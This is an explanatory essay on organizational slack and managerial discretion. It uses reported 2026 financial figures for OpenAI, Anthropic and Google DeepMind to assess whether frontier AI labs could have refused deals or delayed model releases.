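# Organizational slack as evidence of discretion in frontier AI lab decisions

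## What organizational slack is

Organizational slack is the resources an organization has beyond what it must pay out to keep running. Richard Cyert and James March, who studied how companies make decisions, gave the term its standard meaning in 1963. Management researchers have since used it to explain why some companies experiment, survive bad years or put off changes that poorer competitors have to make.

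The idea also bears on a recurring argument about frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab's executives say they had to accept a contract or an investor's terms, or had to ship a model because a rival was about to ship one. An outsider points to the lab's bank balance and replies that they could have said no. The outsider may be right, but the bank balance isn't enough to show it. Some of the money may already be owed to others under contracts, the lab may be able to spend money that isn't in the bank yet, and the executives answer to people who might not let them use the money to turn down a deal or delay a release.

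### Cyert and March's subtraction

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March define slack as the "difference between total resources and total necessary payments". *Folga organizacional* (Gradvohl and Fleck, 2015), a Brazilian review of the field, quotes this definition alongside later ones. In conventional economic theory, slack should be zero in equilibrium, as Suzuki (2013) points out in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, although even very successful firms plainly keep some.

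"Necessary" has a particular meaning here. Cyert and March treat the firm as a coalition of people who want different things: managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers, customers. Each stays only while the firm gives them enough, in money or in some other form. The necessary payment to a member is the least that keeps that member in, so with *n* members the subtraction is

S = R − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

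where S is slack, R is the firm's total resources and each p is one member's minimum. Anything the firm pays above a minimum is slack that it has already handed out. Cyert and March's own examples include dividends higher than shareholders would insist on, wages higher than the staff would need in order to stay, and prices lower than necessary. Perks for executives belong here too, as do departments that grow without anyone worrying about revenue.

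For a lab, the bank balance is at most a part of R. The minimums can also change while the balance stays the same. If a rival doubles its offers to researchers, the minimum needed to keep the lab's own researchers rises, and slack falls before the lab spends anything. Executives who say they had to do a deal are usually making a claim about one of the minimums, that a cloud supplier, an investor or a group of key staff would otherwise have left. An outsider who cites the lab's cash is talking about R, so the two can disagree about whether the lab had a choice even when both have their facts right.

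In this theory, slack keeps the coalition together without settling its quarrels. *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* (Pitelis, 2007) lists three core ideas in Cyert and March's book. Bounded rationality means that managers have limited information and a limited ability to calculate, so they aim for satisfactory results instead of the best imaginable ones. Imperfect environmental matching means that the market does not dictate a single course of action. Unresolved conflict means that contracts never fully reconcile what the members want, and groups inside the firm keep renegotiating. Slack often lets a firm satisfy competing groups without resolving their disagreement, whereas a firm short of money has to choose between them. Cyert and March call this effect of slack "a muting of problems of scarcity". Suppose that a lab's safety researchers want computing time to test a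 model and its product team wants the same time to serve customers. If the lab has enough capacity for both, nobody has to decide which matters more, and an outsider learns little about the lab's priorities from seeing both requests granted.

Cyert and March also describe slack as a stabilizer. In good years the firm absorbs part of its surplus as slack, which slows the rise in its members' expectations. In bad years it draws on that slack to keep its targets. Suzuki argues that, as a result, firms with more slack see smaller gaps between their targets and their results, so they search less hard for ways to improve their current business.

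They first expected struggling firms to innovate more, because problems prompt people to look for solutions. The evidence of the time did not support this, so they used slack to explain why successful firms innovate. Successful firms have spare money, which pays for projects that a tight budget would rule out but that some group inside the firm strongly supports. Pitelis sees a gap in this explanation. Spare money explains how a firm can innovate, but the most vocal group might prefer to spend it on something else. To fill the gap, he turns to the economist Edith Penrose, who argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that firms always have some unused resources. Because the firm has already paid for them, using them costs almost nothing extra, which gives managers a constant reason to find a use for them, typically in expansion.

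Penrose's argument makes it harder for an outsider to predict from a lab's finances whether it will hold back. Idle resources would let a lab wait, but they also give its managers a motive to build the next product, so having them doesn't make restraint likely.

### From a cushion to three types

*On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (Bourgeois, 1981) defines slack as a "cushion of actual or potential resources" that allows an organization to adapt to internal pressures for adjustment or external pressures for a change in policy, and to start changes of strategy itself. A staff revolt over a military contract would be an internal pressure, and a government's request to hold back a model would be an external one. Many later authors adopted this definition. Earlier researchers had said that slack reduced conflict over goals, eased the flow of information and encouraged office politics,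 but they mostly hadn't tried to measure it. Bourgeois proposed ways to do so.

The word "potential" is the larger departure from 1963, because it counts resources that the organization does not yet have.

In 1997, Nohria and Gulati gave a third definition, in which slack is the pool of resources above the minimum needed to produce a given level of output. Gradvohl and Fleck found 65 articles that relied on one or more of these three definitions and 11 that gave no definition. Most researchers overlook the differences between the definitions, but they can change whether a lab's resources count as slack. Suppose a lab has bought computing capacity for its next training run. Measured against planned output, the capacity is not slack, because the run needs it. On Cyert and March's definition, it is slack if the lab could drop the run and still keep everyone it depends on. Arguments about delayed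 models are about whether the planned output was necessary, so Cyert and March's definition fits them better.

In 1983, Bourgeois and Singh divided slack into three types by how easily managers can access it. *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* (Carnes, Xu and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the scheme.

*Available slack*, the most liquid type, is cash and quickly sellable securities that the firm has not yet committed to a purpose. At a lab, this would be money from a funding round that is held in short-term government bonds and not committed to any supplier contract.

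*Recoverable slack* is already absorbed into operations as excess cost, such as surplus stock, machine capacity or overhead staff. At a lab, this might be a team of engineers on a side product that the lab could close. Recovering these resources takes effort. According to the studies that Gradvohl and Fleck reviewed, surplus staff are hard to identify and therefore hard to reassign, and production equipment often suits only a few tasks or needs other resources, such as trained people, to be useful elsewhere.

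*Potential slack* is the money an organization could still raise from outside. Carnes and colleagues describe it in terms of existing debt, which may leave room for more borrowing or rule it out. A lab's undrawn bank credit line is a simple example. Labs also finance themselves by selling shares, so the money investors would still pay for more shares also counts.

Suzuki leaves potential slack out of the analysis because it seems unrealistic to Suzuki to fund innovation with debt. That may be reasonable for an ordinary manufacturer, but it is a bad assumption for companies that rely on outside capital to train their models. An estimate that ignored potential slack would miss much of the money available to a lab. However, potential slack depends on other people's willingness to provide money, which may depend on the decision in dispute. Investors who would buy shares in a lab that ships its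 model on time might pay less for them, or not buy them at all, if the lab waits.

Much of the literature uses a different pair of terms, which Singh introduced in 1986. *Unabsorbed slack* is the same as available slack, and *absorbed slack* is nearly the same as recoverable slack. Potential slack is also uncommitted, but researchers usually treat it separately. In 1988, Sharfman and colleagues called unabsorbed slack "high-discretion" and absorbed slack "low-discretion". Managers can redirect cash to almost anything, whereas absorbed slack already has a use, and often people who would object to losing it. Researchers who compare many firms estimate each type of slack from accounting ratios.

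Time is another form of slack, according to Gradvohl and Fleck. Several papers in their review recommend it for organizations, such as nuclear power plants, whose technologies could harm the people around them. Staff need time not scheduled for production to learn how the technology behaves and what its risks are. A lab that holds back a finished model for more testing uses this kind of slack. It also needs financial slack, because it must keep paying salaries and cloud bills while the model earns nothing.

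### Discretion

Slack describes an organization's resources, but not whether its leaders were free to use them to refuse or to wait. That freedom is a matter of discretion, which Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein defined in 1987 as the latitude of action open to a decision maker in a given situation.

Hambrick and Finkelstein were trying to reconcile two schools of thought, as *Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) recounts. Population ecologists held that organizations are largely unable to change because past investment, specialized staff, legal barriers and the need to look legitimate leave managers little to decide. Strategic choice theorists held that managers set the goals and pick the markets, and that results follow from these choices. Hambrick and Finkelstein replied that the constraints vary in strength, so some executives have a great deal of discretion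 and others almost none. They traced this variation to three sources.

One source of discretion is the environment, mainly the industry. Hambrick and Finkelstein expected discretion to be higher where products differ a lot between firms, where the market is growing and where demand is volatile. They expected it to be lower where a few firms dominate, where regulation is heavy, or where competitors, suppliers or buyers are powerful. Later findings are mixed, and at least one study found that unstable demand went with less discretion. Frontier AI has features from both lists. The market is growing fast, but a lab depends on a small number of companies for its chips and data centers.

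The organization itself is another source of discretion. Age, size, an ingrained culture and insiders whose standing depends on the current strategy all slow change, and heavy capital spending ties a firm to its present course. Wangrow and colleagues write that transferable resources, such as cash reserves, unused borrowing capacity and spare talent, let executives consider a wider range of options. These resources are slack, which is one factor within one of the theory's three sources of discretion. Wangrow and colleagues give Google as one example. In 2015 it had abundant resources, but its executives probably still faced bureaucracy and costs that narrowed what they could do.

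The last source is the manager. Executives in identical positions see different options, depending on how well they tolerate ambiguity, how secure their own power is and how attached they are to the status quo. Psychologists use "locus of control" to mean whether people believe that events depend on their own actions or on luck and outside forces. A 1982 study by Miller and colleagues found that chief executives who believed events depended on their own actions innovated more, took greater risks and were more willing to follow a different strategy from their competitors. A common defense of AI releases is that a rival would have shipped anyway. Some executives who say this are describing a real constraint, but others may say it because they tend to believe that outside forces determine events.

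*Assessing the Generalizability of Managerial Discretion* (Haj Youssef and Christodoulou, 2017) restates two conditions that Hambrick and Finkelstein set for discretion: the executive must be aware of the alternative actions, and those actions must fall inside the "zone of acceptance" of powerful stakeholders. An option that a lab could easily afford, but that would get its chief executive fired, lies outside that zone. For decisions at AI labs, discretion is therefore the range of actions that the organization could survive and its controllers would tolerate. Slack is good evidence that a lab could survive an action, but weak evidence that its controllers would tolerate it. Slack also does not determine what managers choose. Some of the researchers Suzuki reviews conclude that it gives managers more freedom but has no built-in effect on how they use it.

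Nobody has a ready-made score for a lab's discretion. In 2017, Andersen argued in *The concept of managerial discretion in corporate governance* that no one had produced a tested and reliable measure covering all three sources of discretion. A published reply, *Reaffirming the importance of managerial discretion in corporate governance*, answered that several studies had measured the concept and that some had shown their measures to be valid. Both claims can be true, since a study can measure part of the concept well. Most studies have used industry characteristics as a proxy. Others have asked experts, as Haj Youssef and Christodoulou did when they had 54 scholars rate how much discretion chief executives have in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Ratings of whole countries or industries can't establish whether one company could have turned down one contract in a particular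 month. That requires evidence about the company, starting with whose tolerance its executives needed.

### Who owns and who controls the three labs

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its shareholders are Microsoft, other investors, employees and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation controls the company because it can appoint and remove the directors.

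Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Its founders, employees and outside investors, including Amazon and Google, own its shares. Under the structure it set up as a private company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the business, can choose a majority of the board.

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of it. Alphabet's management controls the lab and ultimately answers to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

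## How slack can show that a lab had a choice

When executives say that they had to take a deal or ship a model, an outsider can test the claim by estimating what the alternative would have cost and whether the lab could have afforded it. The outsider first identifies the decision, its date, and the alternative. The outsider then estimates the price of restraint, which is the revenue and funding that the lab gives up by refusing the deal or delaying the release, plus any costs that the refusal or delay adds. Finally, the outsider estimates the lab's uncommitted resources on that date and compares them with the price of restraint.

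### From the decision to the comparison

The date at which slack is measured matters because a lab's resources can change enormously in a day. Anthropic expected about $79.4 billion from its first public sale of shares in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That money isn't evidence that Anthropic was free to refuse a contract two months earlier. An outsider could argue that investors would already have paid in September, but that claim is about potential slack and needs separate evidence.

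The alternative has to be specific. "Waiting" could mean holding a model for two weeks or for a year, or releasing it to fifty customers instead of everyone. "Refusing" could mean walking away from a contract or insisting on narrower terms. Executives who say they had no choice are claiming that no alternative was feasible, so one feasible alternative is enough to prove them wrong. But that alternative must also have met the critics' objection. If they wanted three more months of testing, showing that the lab had the resources for one more week is not enough.

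The price of restraint is the difference between a lab's finances with and without it, so late sales count for less than sales lost to a rival. Costs may not fall much during a delay. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers' usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, which draws on the prospectus the company had to file before selling shares. Anthropic also told investors that new models drive this usage, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. Delaying a model therefore holds back revenue while the cloud bills continue. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither was locked into a long-term contract, according to L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO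 filing* (2026), so the price would jump if a delay drove one of them away. However, companies write risk disclosures to cover what might go wrong, so an outsider can't use these passages to work out how much a particular delay would cost.

To estimate a lab's uncommitted resources, the outsider subtracts what the lab has already promised to pay, and must decide how many years of payments to count. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that Anthropic had about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which about $70.7 billion fell due within 12 months of September 30, 2026. Subtracting all future commitments from today's cash would make almost any company look insolvent, because it ignores the revenue that will arrive before the later bills are due. For a three-month delay, subtracting only the coming year's payments makes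 more sense, unless the delay would also damage revenue in later years.

### The cover ratio

The outsider can then put the comparison into one number, the cover ratio, which is not a standard measure in accounting or in research on slack:

cover ratio = uncommitted resources ÷ price of restraint

A hypothetical lab has $20 billion in cash and $5 billion of net committed payments (promised payments minus expected income) over the coming year. That leaves $15 billion uncommitted. If delaying a model costs $2 billion, the cover ratio is 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5, so the lab could pay for the delay several times over.

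Now suppose that the delay would also make investors abandon a $30 billion funding round. The price of restraint rises to $32 billion and the ratio falls to 15 ÷ 32, or about 0.47. The cash and the length of the delay are the same as before, so the dispute depends on what investors would have done. The outsider doesn't need to know exactly how much they would have withheld. If it was less than $13 billion, a little under half of the round, the ratio stays above 1.

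It would be a mistake to count the round among the lab's resources as potential slack but leave its loss out of the price. The result would be 45 ÷ 2 = 22.5, which is nearly fifty times too high if the delay would have ended the round.

A lab with a ratio below 1 might still have survived without the round. The invented lab would end the year with $13 billion. But it couldn't replace the $32 billion it gave up, so it would have to drop whatever the round was going to pay for, perhaps a larger training run. Its ability to drop the run depends on whether the run was necessary, which is again Cyert and March's question about minimum payments. A high ratio is therefore better evidence against a claim of necessity than a low ratio is for one.

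### Four claims of necessity

When a lab says "we had to", it can mean at least four things: that it would have run out of money, that investors would have left, that it lacked computing capacity, or that it would have lost its position among its rivals. A different kind of slack is relevant to each claim.

| Claim | Available slack | Recoverable slack | Potential slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| We would have run out of money | Refutes the claim if the cover ratio is well above 1 | Helps if the lab could have freed it in time | Refutes the claim if funders would still have paid after the refusal or delay |
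| Investors would have left | Shows only that the lab could have managed without them for a while | The same, if the lab could have cut costs quickly | Refutes the claim if the investors would have stayed; replacements make their leaving matter less |
| We lacked computing capacity | Helps only if a supplier had capacity to sell | Refutes the claim if the lab could have moved enough capacity from other work | Helps only if a supplier had capacity to sell |
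| We would have lost our position | Does not settle it | Does not settle it | Does not settle it |

Claims about investors assume both that they would have left and that the lab couldn't do without them. The lab's cash is evidence only about the second assumption. The effect on the lab also depends on what "leaving" means. An investor who skips the next funding round withholds new money. A shareholder who sells listed shares takes nothing out of the lab's account, because the buyer pays the seller, although a lower share price means the lab will raise less when it next sells shares. An investor with enough votes might replace directors.

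At Anthropic, investors have had little prospect of doing that since the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October version of its prospectus, describes a special share that gives the founders, acting together, 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust keeps its power over the board, and the strategic business partners mainly hold shares without votes. The L.A. Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says public shareholders have "zero voice" in running the company. Each ordinary share does carry a vote, but the founders can outvote all the other shareholders. Anthropic's executives would therefore find it hard to argue that public shareholders would have voted them out for delaying a model. They could more plausibly argue that investors would have paid less for the next batch of shares.

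A lab's cash is a weaker test of its claims about computing capacity, because a lab with $15 billion in the bank may still find nobody with enough chips to rent out next month. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for infrastructure, and it warned investors that its cloud providers also compete with it and could favor their own models when they allocate capacity, according to NDTV Profit. Cash doesn't remove that kind of bargaining power. But the lab may have had the capacity and been using it for something else. Any company has to divide its funds, and Anthropic told investors that it must split limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety work, according to Wang and Soni. If a lab says it had no capacity for more safety tests, an outsider should ask what else was running that week and whether it could have waited.

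Having money doesn't by itself refute the claim about position, because customers and researchers may still leave a rich lab if a rival releases a better model while the lab waits. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads a stronger claim in the filing, that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can take over the work of improving themselves, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

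An outsider testing this kind of claim needs evidence of how close the rival's release was, how many customers switched after earlier delays, and whether those customers came back. Slack matters indirectly, since a rich lab can cut prices or buy more computing power to catch up.

The argument about position shows only that the lab had to release the model to stay in front, and a lab in third place with $15 billion still exists. Executives might reply that investors abandon labs in third place. That is a claim about money over a longer period, so the outsider can add the lost funding to the price of restraint and recalculate the cover ratio. Or they might reply that only a leading lab can influence how everyone else builds AI. The lab's finances have almost no bearing on that argument.

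### How far slack should change an outsider's mind

Slack rarely settles the matter, so it helps to ask how much more likely the observed slack would be if the lab was free than if it was constrained. Here "free" means that the lab had the discretion to take the named alternative. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds of free to constrained, after seeing the slack = prior odds × P(slack | free) ÷ P(slack | constrained)

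The prior odds are the outsider's odds, before looking at the lab's finances, that the lab was free. P(slack | free) is the probability of seeing this much slack if the lab was free, and P(slack | constrained) is the probability of seeing it if the lab was constrained. If the two probabilities are about equal, the slack barely changes the odds.

A large bank balance on its own is usually weak evidence that a lab had a choice. A lab that has promised to pay for years of computing capacity has to raise huge sums, and it holds some of that money before paying it out. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, but thezvi puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. To illustrate with invented probabilities, since nobody has measured the real rates, suppose that 80% of free labs and 70% of constrained labs would have more than $10 billion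 in the bank. For an outsider who began at even odds, seeing such a balance would raise the probability that the lab was free from 50% to about 53%.

A high cover ratio is better evidence because it accounts for the lab's commitments and what it would have lost. How much better depends on which constraint the outsider has in mind. Suppose 40% of free labs have a ratio above 5, compared with 2% of labs that would have run out of money. If running out of money were the only possible constraint, a ratio above 5 would raise the outsider's estimate of the probability that the lab was free from 50% to about 95%.

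But suppose the outsider starts with a 50% probability that the lab was free, 10% that it would have run out of money, and 40% that it would have lost its position in a way that its controllers wouldn't accept. Rich labs can fear their rivals as much as poor ones do, so suppose also that 40% of labs in that last group have a ratio above 5, the same share as among free labs. Seeing such a ratio lowers the probability that the lab would have run out of money from 10% to under 1%, but raises the probability that it was free only from 50% to about 55%. Critics who prove that a lab had plenty of money may therefore think they have shown that it had a choice, when they have mostly ruled out the less likely of the two constraints.

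Outsiders can also count the same evidence of slack twice. A single $30 billion round adds to a lab's cash and lengthens the time until that cash runs out. These are two measures of the same fact, so an outsider who multiplies the odds once for each will end up far too confident. The round may also produce headlines about investors who wanted more shares than they could get, and those headlines do add some information about potential slack.

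### Constrained with slack, free without it

Slack alone doesn't guarantee discretion. Ponomareva, Shen and Umans (2019), in *Organizational Discretion, Board Control, and Shareholder Wealth*, argue that a company's resources and industry limit its managers' options, and that the board's control over decisions narrows them further. They don't test this theory. They also cite older studies in which boards rarely challenged managers unless performance had dropped significantly. If lab boards behave the same way, directors may tolerate a refusal at first but stop once the lost revenue shows up in the results. Slack would then be better evidence that a lab was free to delay for a month than for a year.

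The law can close off options that a lab could easily afford. In 2026, the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to make its models available for every lawful use. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic can afford to fight the designation in court, but its money doesn't determine the outcome. The law can also give a lab more discretion. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors have a legal basis for accepting some loss of profit.

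Staff are another limit. Anthropic listed failure to keep key staff among its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Higher pay may keep people who have a better offer elsewhere, but it may not keep those who object to a military contract, or who joined to build the most capable models and don't want a long pause.

Slack also isn't strictly necessary for a lab to have a choice, since the lab may accept the loss. The invented lab with a ratio of 0.47 could delay its model, lose the funding round, cancel its larger training run and carry on as a smaller company. In September 2026, according to the L.A. Times, OpenAI held back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, signaled that the company wouldn't go ahead with a stock market listing. OpenAI's decision is enough to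 show that it was able to hold the model back, but its accounts matter for judging how long it could keep doing so.

When a lab accepts a deal, there is no such direct evidence. *Managerial Discretion: Exploring the Black Box of Demographic Research*, a theoretical paper, argues that managers discover how much discretion they have only by acting and seeing how others react, so researchers can assess it only afterwards. A lab finds out whether its investors would leave over a refusal only by refusing, so if it signs, an outsider has to estimate from its slack what would have happened.

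### Room to act and the motive for acting

Even a convincing estimate shows only that the lab had room to act differently, not why it acted as it did. If a lab shipped when it could have waited three months, its executives may have wanted the revenue, or they may have believed the model was already safe and waiting would achieve nothing. The cover ratio would be the same in both cases.

Executives may also have failed to see how much discretion they had. *Exploring the Black Box* describes a 1997 study in which Carpenter and Golden asked people to rate how much discretion they had in a set of fixed situations. In situations where industry experts saw little discretion, people who believed that events depended on their own actions saw more than people who did not. An executive can therefore be sincere but wrong in saying "we had no choice", so slack may show that the statement was false, but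 it is not evidence that the executive was lying.

Asking executives how much choice they had doesn't help much. Haj Youssef, Christodoulou and Dassler (2015), in *How Formal and Informal Institutions of Middle Eastern Countries Influence Managerial Discretion*, avoided surveying executives about their own discretion because executives tend to exaggerate their influence over results and so would overstate their freedom. An executive defending an unpopular contract has an incentive to understate that freedom.

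On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and said that the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", as Hindustan Times reports. The new money makes the promise easier for Anthropic to keep, but evidence of resolve would have to come from a decision to wait when waiting was expensive.

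## Cash, burn and spending already promised

Anthropic's prospectus now gives most of the figures an outsider needs to estimate the company's uncommitted resources. OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially, so outsiders still depend on leaks about its finances. Google DeepMind spends Alphabet's money and has no runway of its own.

### OpenAI's runway

Cash burn is the net cash that a company loses over a period, leaving out money it raises from investors. Runway is the time until its cash runs out at a stated rate of burn:

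runway = cash ÷ cash burn per year

OpenAI ended 2025 with roughly $40 billion in cash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). By the end of March it had over $73 billion in cash and marketable securities, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist (2026), which drew on documents OpenAI shared with shareholders. By the end of September it had more than $100 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a December report by The Information that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027.

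At $40 billion a year, the $100 billion in cash would last 2.5 years, from the end of September 2026 until about March 2029.

A year-by-year count is more careful. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which leaves $41.3 billion to burn in the rest of the year. If it burned that evenly, it would use about $14 billion in the last quarter, start 2027 with about $86 billion and finish that year with about $46 billion. If it burned $40 billion a year from 2028, the money would last until early 2029. If it burned $85 billion in 2028, as it forecast at the beginning of 2026, the money would run out by the middle of that year.

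The estimate varies even more if the outsider projects from a quarter with low burn. The $73 billion OpenAI had in March would have lasted nearly five years at the first quarter's rate, and Ekonomist concluded that the company wouldn't need new capital soon if that rate continued. The rate didn't continue, and at $45 billion a year the same $73 billion lasts about 19 months.

The formula leaves out new money from investors, which can arrive faster than the company burns cash. OpenAI's balance rose between March and September even though it was burning cash throughout. But an announced investment isn't cash until the company receives it. CNA (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in September that OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March. If all of it had arrived that month, OpenAI would have ended March with about $158 billion, more than twice what it actually had. About $85 billion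 of the round was therefore still to come, and an outsider who counted the full $122 billion as available slack would have overestimated OpenAI's slack by that amount.

Burn also differs from Cyert and March's necessary payments. When OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, it planned to spend $32 billion that year on training models, according to The Decoder. Without training, it would have brought in about $7 billion more than it spent. OpenAI couldn't stop training for long and stay a frontier lab, and it may have to pay for the computers even if it leaves them idle. Still, its runway shrinks mostly because it spends on future models.

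### How OpenAI's forecasts changed

OpenAI's forecast of its 2026 cash burn grew more than fivefold in less than two years. The table gives its forecasts in billions of dollars. The first three columns come from The Decoder and the last from CNA, both relaying reports by The Information.

| Year | Forecast in early 2025 | Forecast in the third quarter of 2025 | Forecast in early 2026 | Report of December 2026 |
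|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8 | 17 | 25 | 45 |
| 2027 | 20 | 35 | 57 | 40 |
| 2028 | 11 | 47 | 85 | no figure |

OpenAI's longer-term forecasts also rose. In September 2025, it expected to burn $115 billion through 2029, nearly $80 billion more than it had previously expected (Jacobs, 2025, *OpenAI forecasts massive $115 billion cash burn by 2029*). Its early 2026 forecasts for the five years to 2030 add up to a net burn of $179 billion. By September 2026, the forecast for the same five years had risen to $278 billion, according to CNA.

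OpenAI's cash burn rose because its costs grew faster than its revenue. The company slightly beat its own revenue forecast for 2025, and by late 2026 it expected $35 billion for the year instead of $30 billion. But in 2025, demand for ChatGPT and for OpenAI's services to developers exceeded expectations, so the company had to buy more expensive computing capacity at short notice. A lab can therefore burn more cash because its products are popular. This also affects how much money a lab loses by delaying a model, since it forgoes the revenue but avoids the cost of serving the model to customers.

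The forecast for 2027 is the only one that fell, and it depends on OpenAI tripling its revenue to $105 billion. In early 2026 the company expected 2027 revenue of about $62 billion. If revenue matched that earlier forecast and spending followed the current plan, OpenAI would burn about $83 billion in 2027 and run out of money around the start of 2028. It would probably cut spending or raise more money before then.

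Runway estimates can support claims about short delays, but they are too unstable to support confident claims about long ones. Suppose the annual burn forecast is wrong by $20 billion. If a critic says that OpenAI could have delayed a model by two months, the error over that period would be about $3.3 billion, which is small next to $100 billion in cash. If the critic says that OpenAI could have paused for three years, the error would be $60 billion.

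### Anthropic's cash and its $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, yet at the end of June it still had most of the money it had ever raised. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint, and held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. It had therefore used a net $9.4 billion of investors' money, because customers had paid for the rest of its spending. It still had about $132 billion at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

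The loss came mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. Anthropic had borrowed billions this way from backers such as Amazon and Google (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion at the time. If the shares triple in value, the company owes the investor shares worth $3 billion. Its accounts show a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash.

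This kind of revaluation made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion first-half loss. The operating loss, which is the loss from running the business, was $693 million, so the total isn't evidence that Anthropic was short of money. The revaluation charge grew because investors valued the company more highly, which usually makes it easier to sell new shares.

Operating cash flow is a better guide. It measures the cash that a company's ordinary business brings in or uses up, before counting equipment purchases or money raised. thezvi puts Anthropic's cash flow at positive $3.9 billion for the first half, and Tom's Hardware puts its operating cash flow at about $2.6 billion for the third quarter. Some of this was interest on investors' money, which came to more than $1 billion in the first half.

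When operating cash flow is positive, the runway formula gives no date at which the money runs out. Anthropic was also close to breaking even on an operating basis. A software founder quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) calculated that about 4% more revenue would have erased its operating loss for the first nine months of the year. By the same arithmetic, 4% less revenue would have roughly doubled that loss, to about $2.6 billion, or 2% of its cash. Anthropic could easily afford a delay that cost this much, unless it had already committed the cash to future bills.

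### What Anthropic has promised to pay

By November, Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Hindustan Times puts a slightly earlier total, $895 billion, at nearly seven times Anthropic's cash. But much of the spending extends through 2045, and only about 8% of the total falls due in the year to the end of September 2027.

The total also depends on which spending is counted. In September, Reuters saw a draft prospectus with at least $518 billion of planned spending, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. In October, outsiders added up the contracts in the public version and got as much as $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating the $807 billion as a fixed debt, because it combines binding commitments with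 spending that might never happen. Anthropic's own later totals of $895.4 billion and $900.9 billion exclude $125 billion to $150 billion of planned spending on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD, because those deals set no fixed amount.

The exit terms of spending commitments matter more than their total in a dispute about discretion, so the table sorts Anthropic's largest disclosed deals by how easily the company can get out of them.

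| Supplier | Amount | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161 billion | None, except if one side defaults |
| Google | About $121 billion | Can use less, but must pay the shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Can use less, but must pay the shortfall; can leave if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Can leave only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach |
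| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice |
| AMD | Over $20 billion expected | No fixed amount to pay |

Reuters reported that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The draft's figures show that the rest came from deals with SpaceX, then worth up to $84.5 billion, and AMD. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom accounted for about $414 billion, or 80% of the total.

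Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's services by April 2036, and a "true-up" clause makes it pay any shortfall, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. If it used only $80 billion of services, it would owe Amazon another $30 billion. If Anthropic delayed a model for three months and used fewer Amazon computers during that time, it may pay no penalty as long as it made up the usage later, unless the contract also sets yearly minimums. If it stopped growing for years, it would have to pay for capacity it didn't need.

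The SpaceX contracts are much less binding than their size suggests. SpaceX disclosed one of them in its prospectus in May, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the investment site InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026). The total is up to $45 billion, but once Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, it is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. Sources disagree about when that right begins. Mint mentions only the 90 days, whereas Muppidi and Hirsch write that Anthropic can use the exit from 2027. If they are right, the contracts bound Anthropic for the last months of 2026.

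Anthropic can cut its costs by canceling the contracts, but SpaceX can also end them on the same notice, so Anthropic is less certain that it will still have the computers next year. If Anthropic canceled, it would lose whatever revenue those computers were bringing in.

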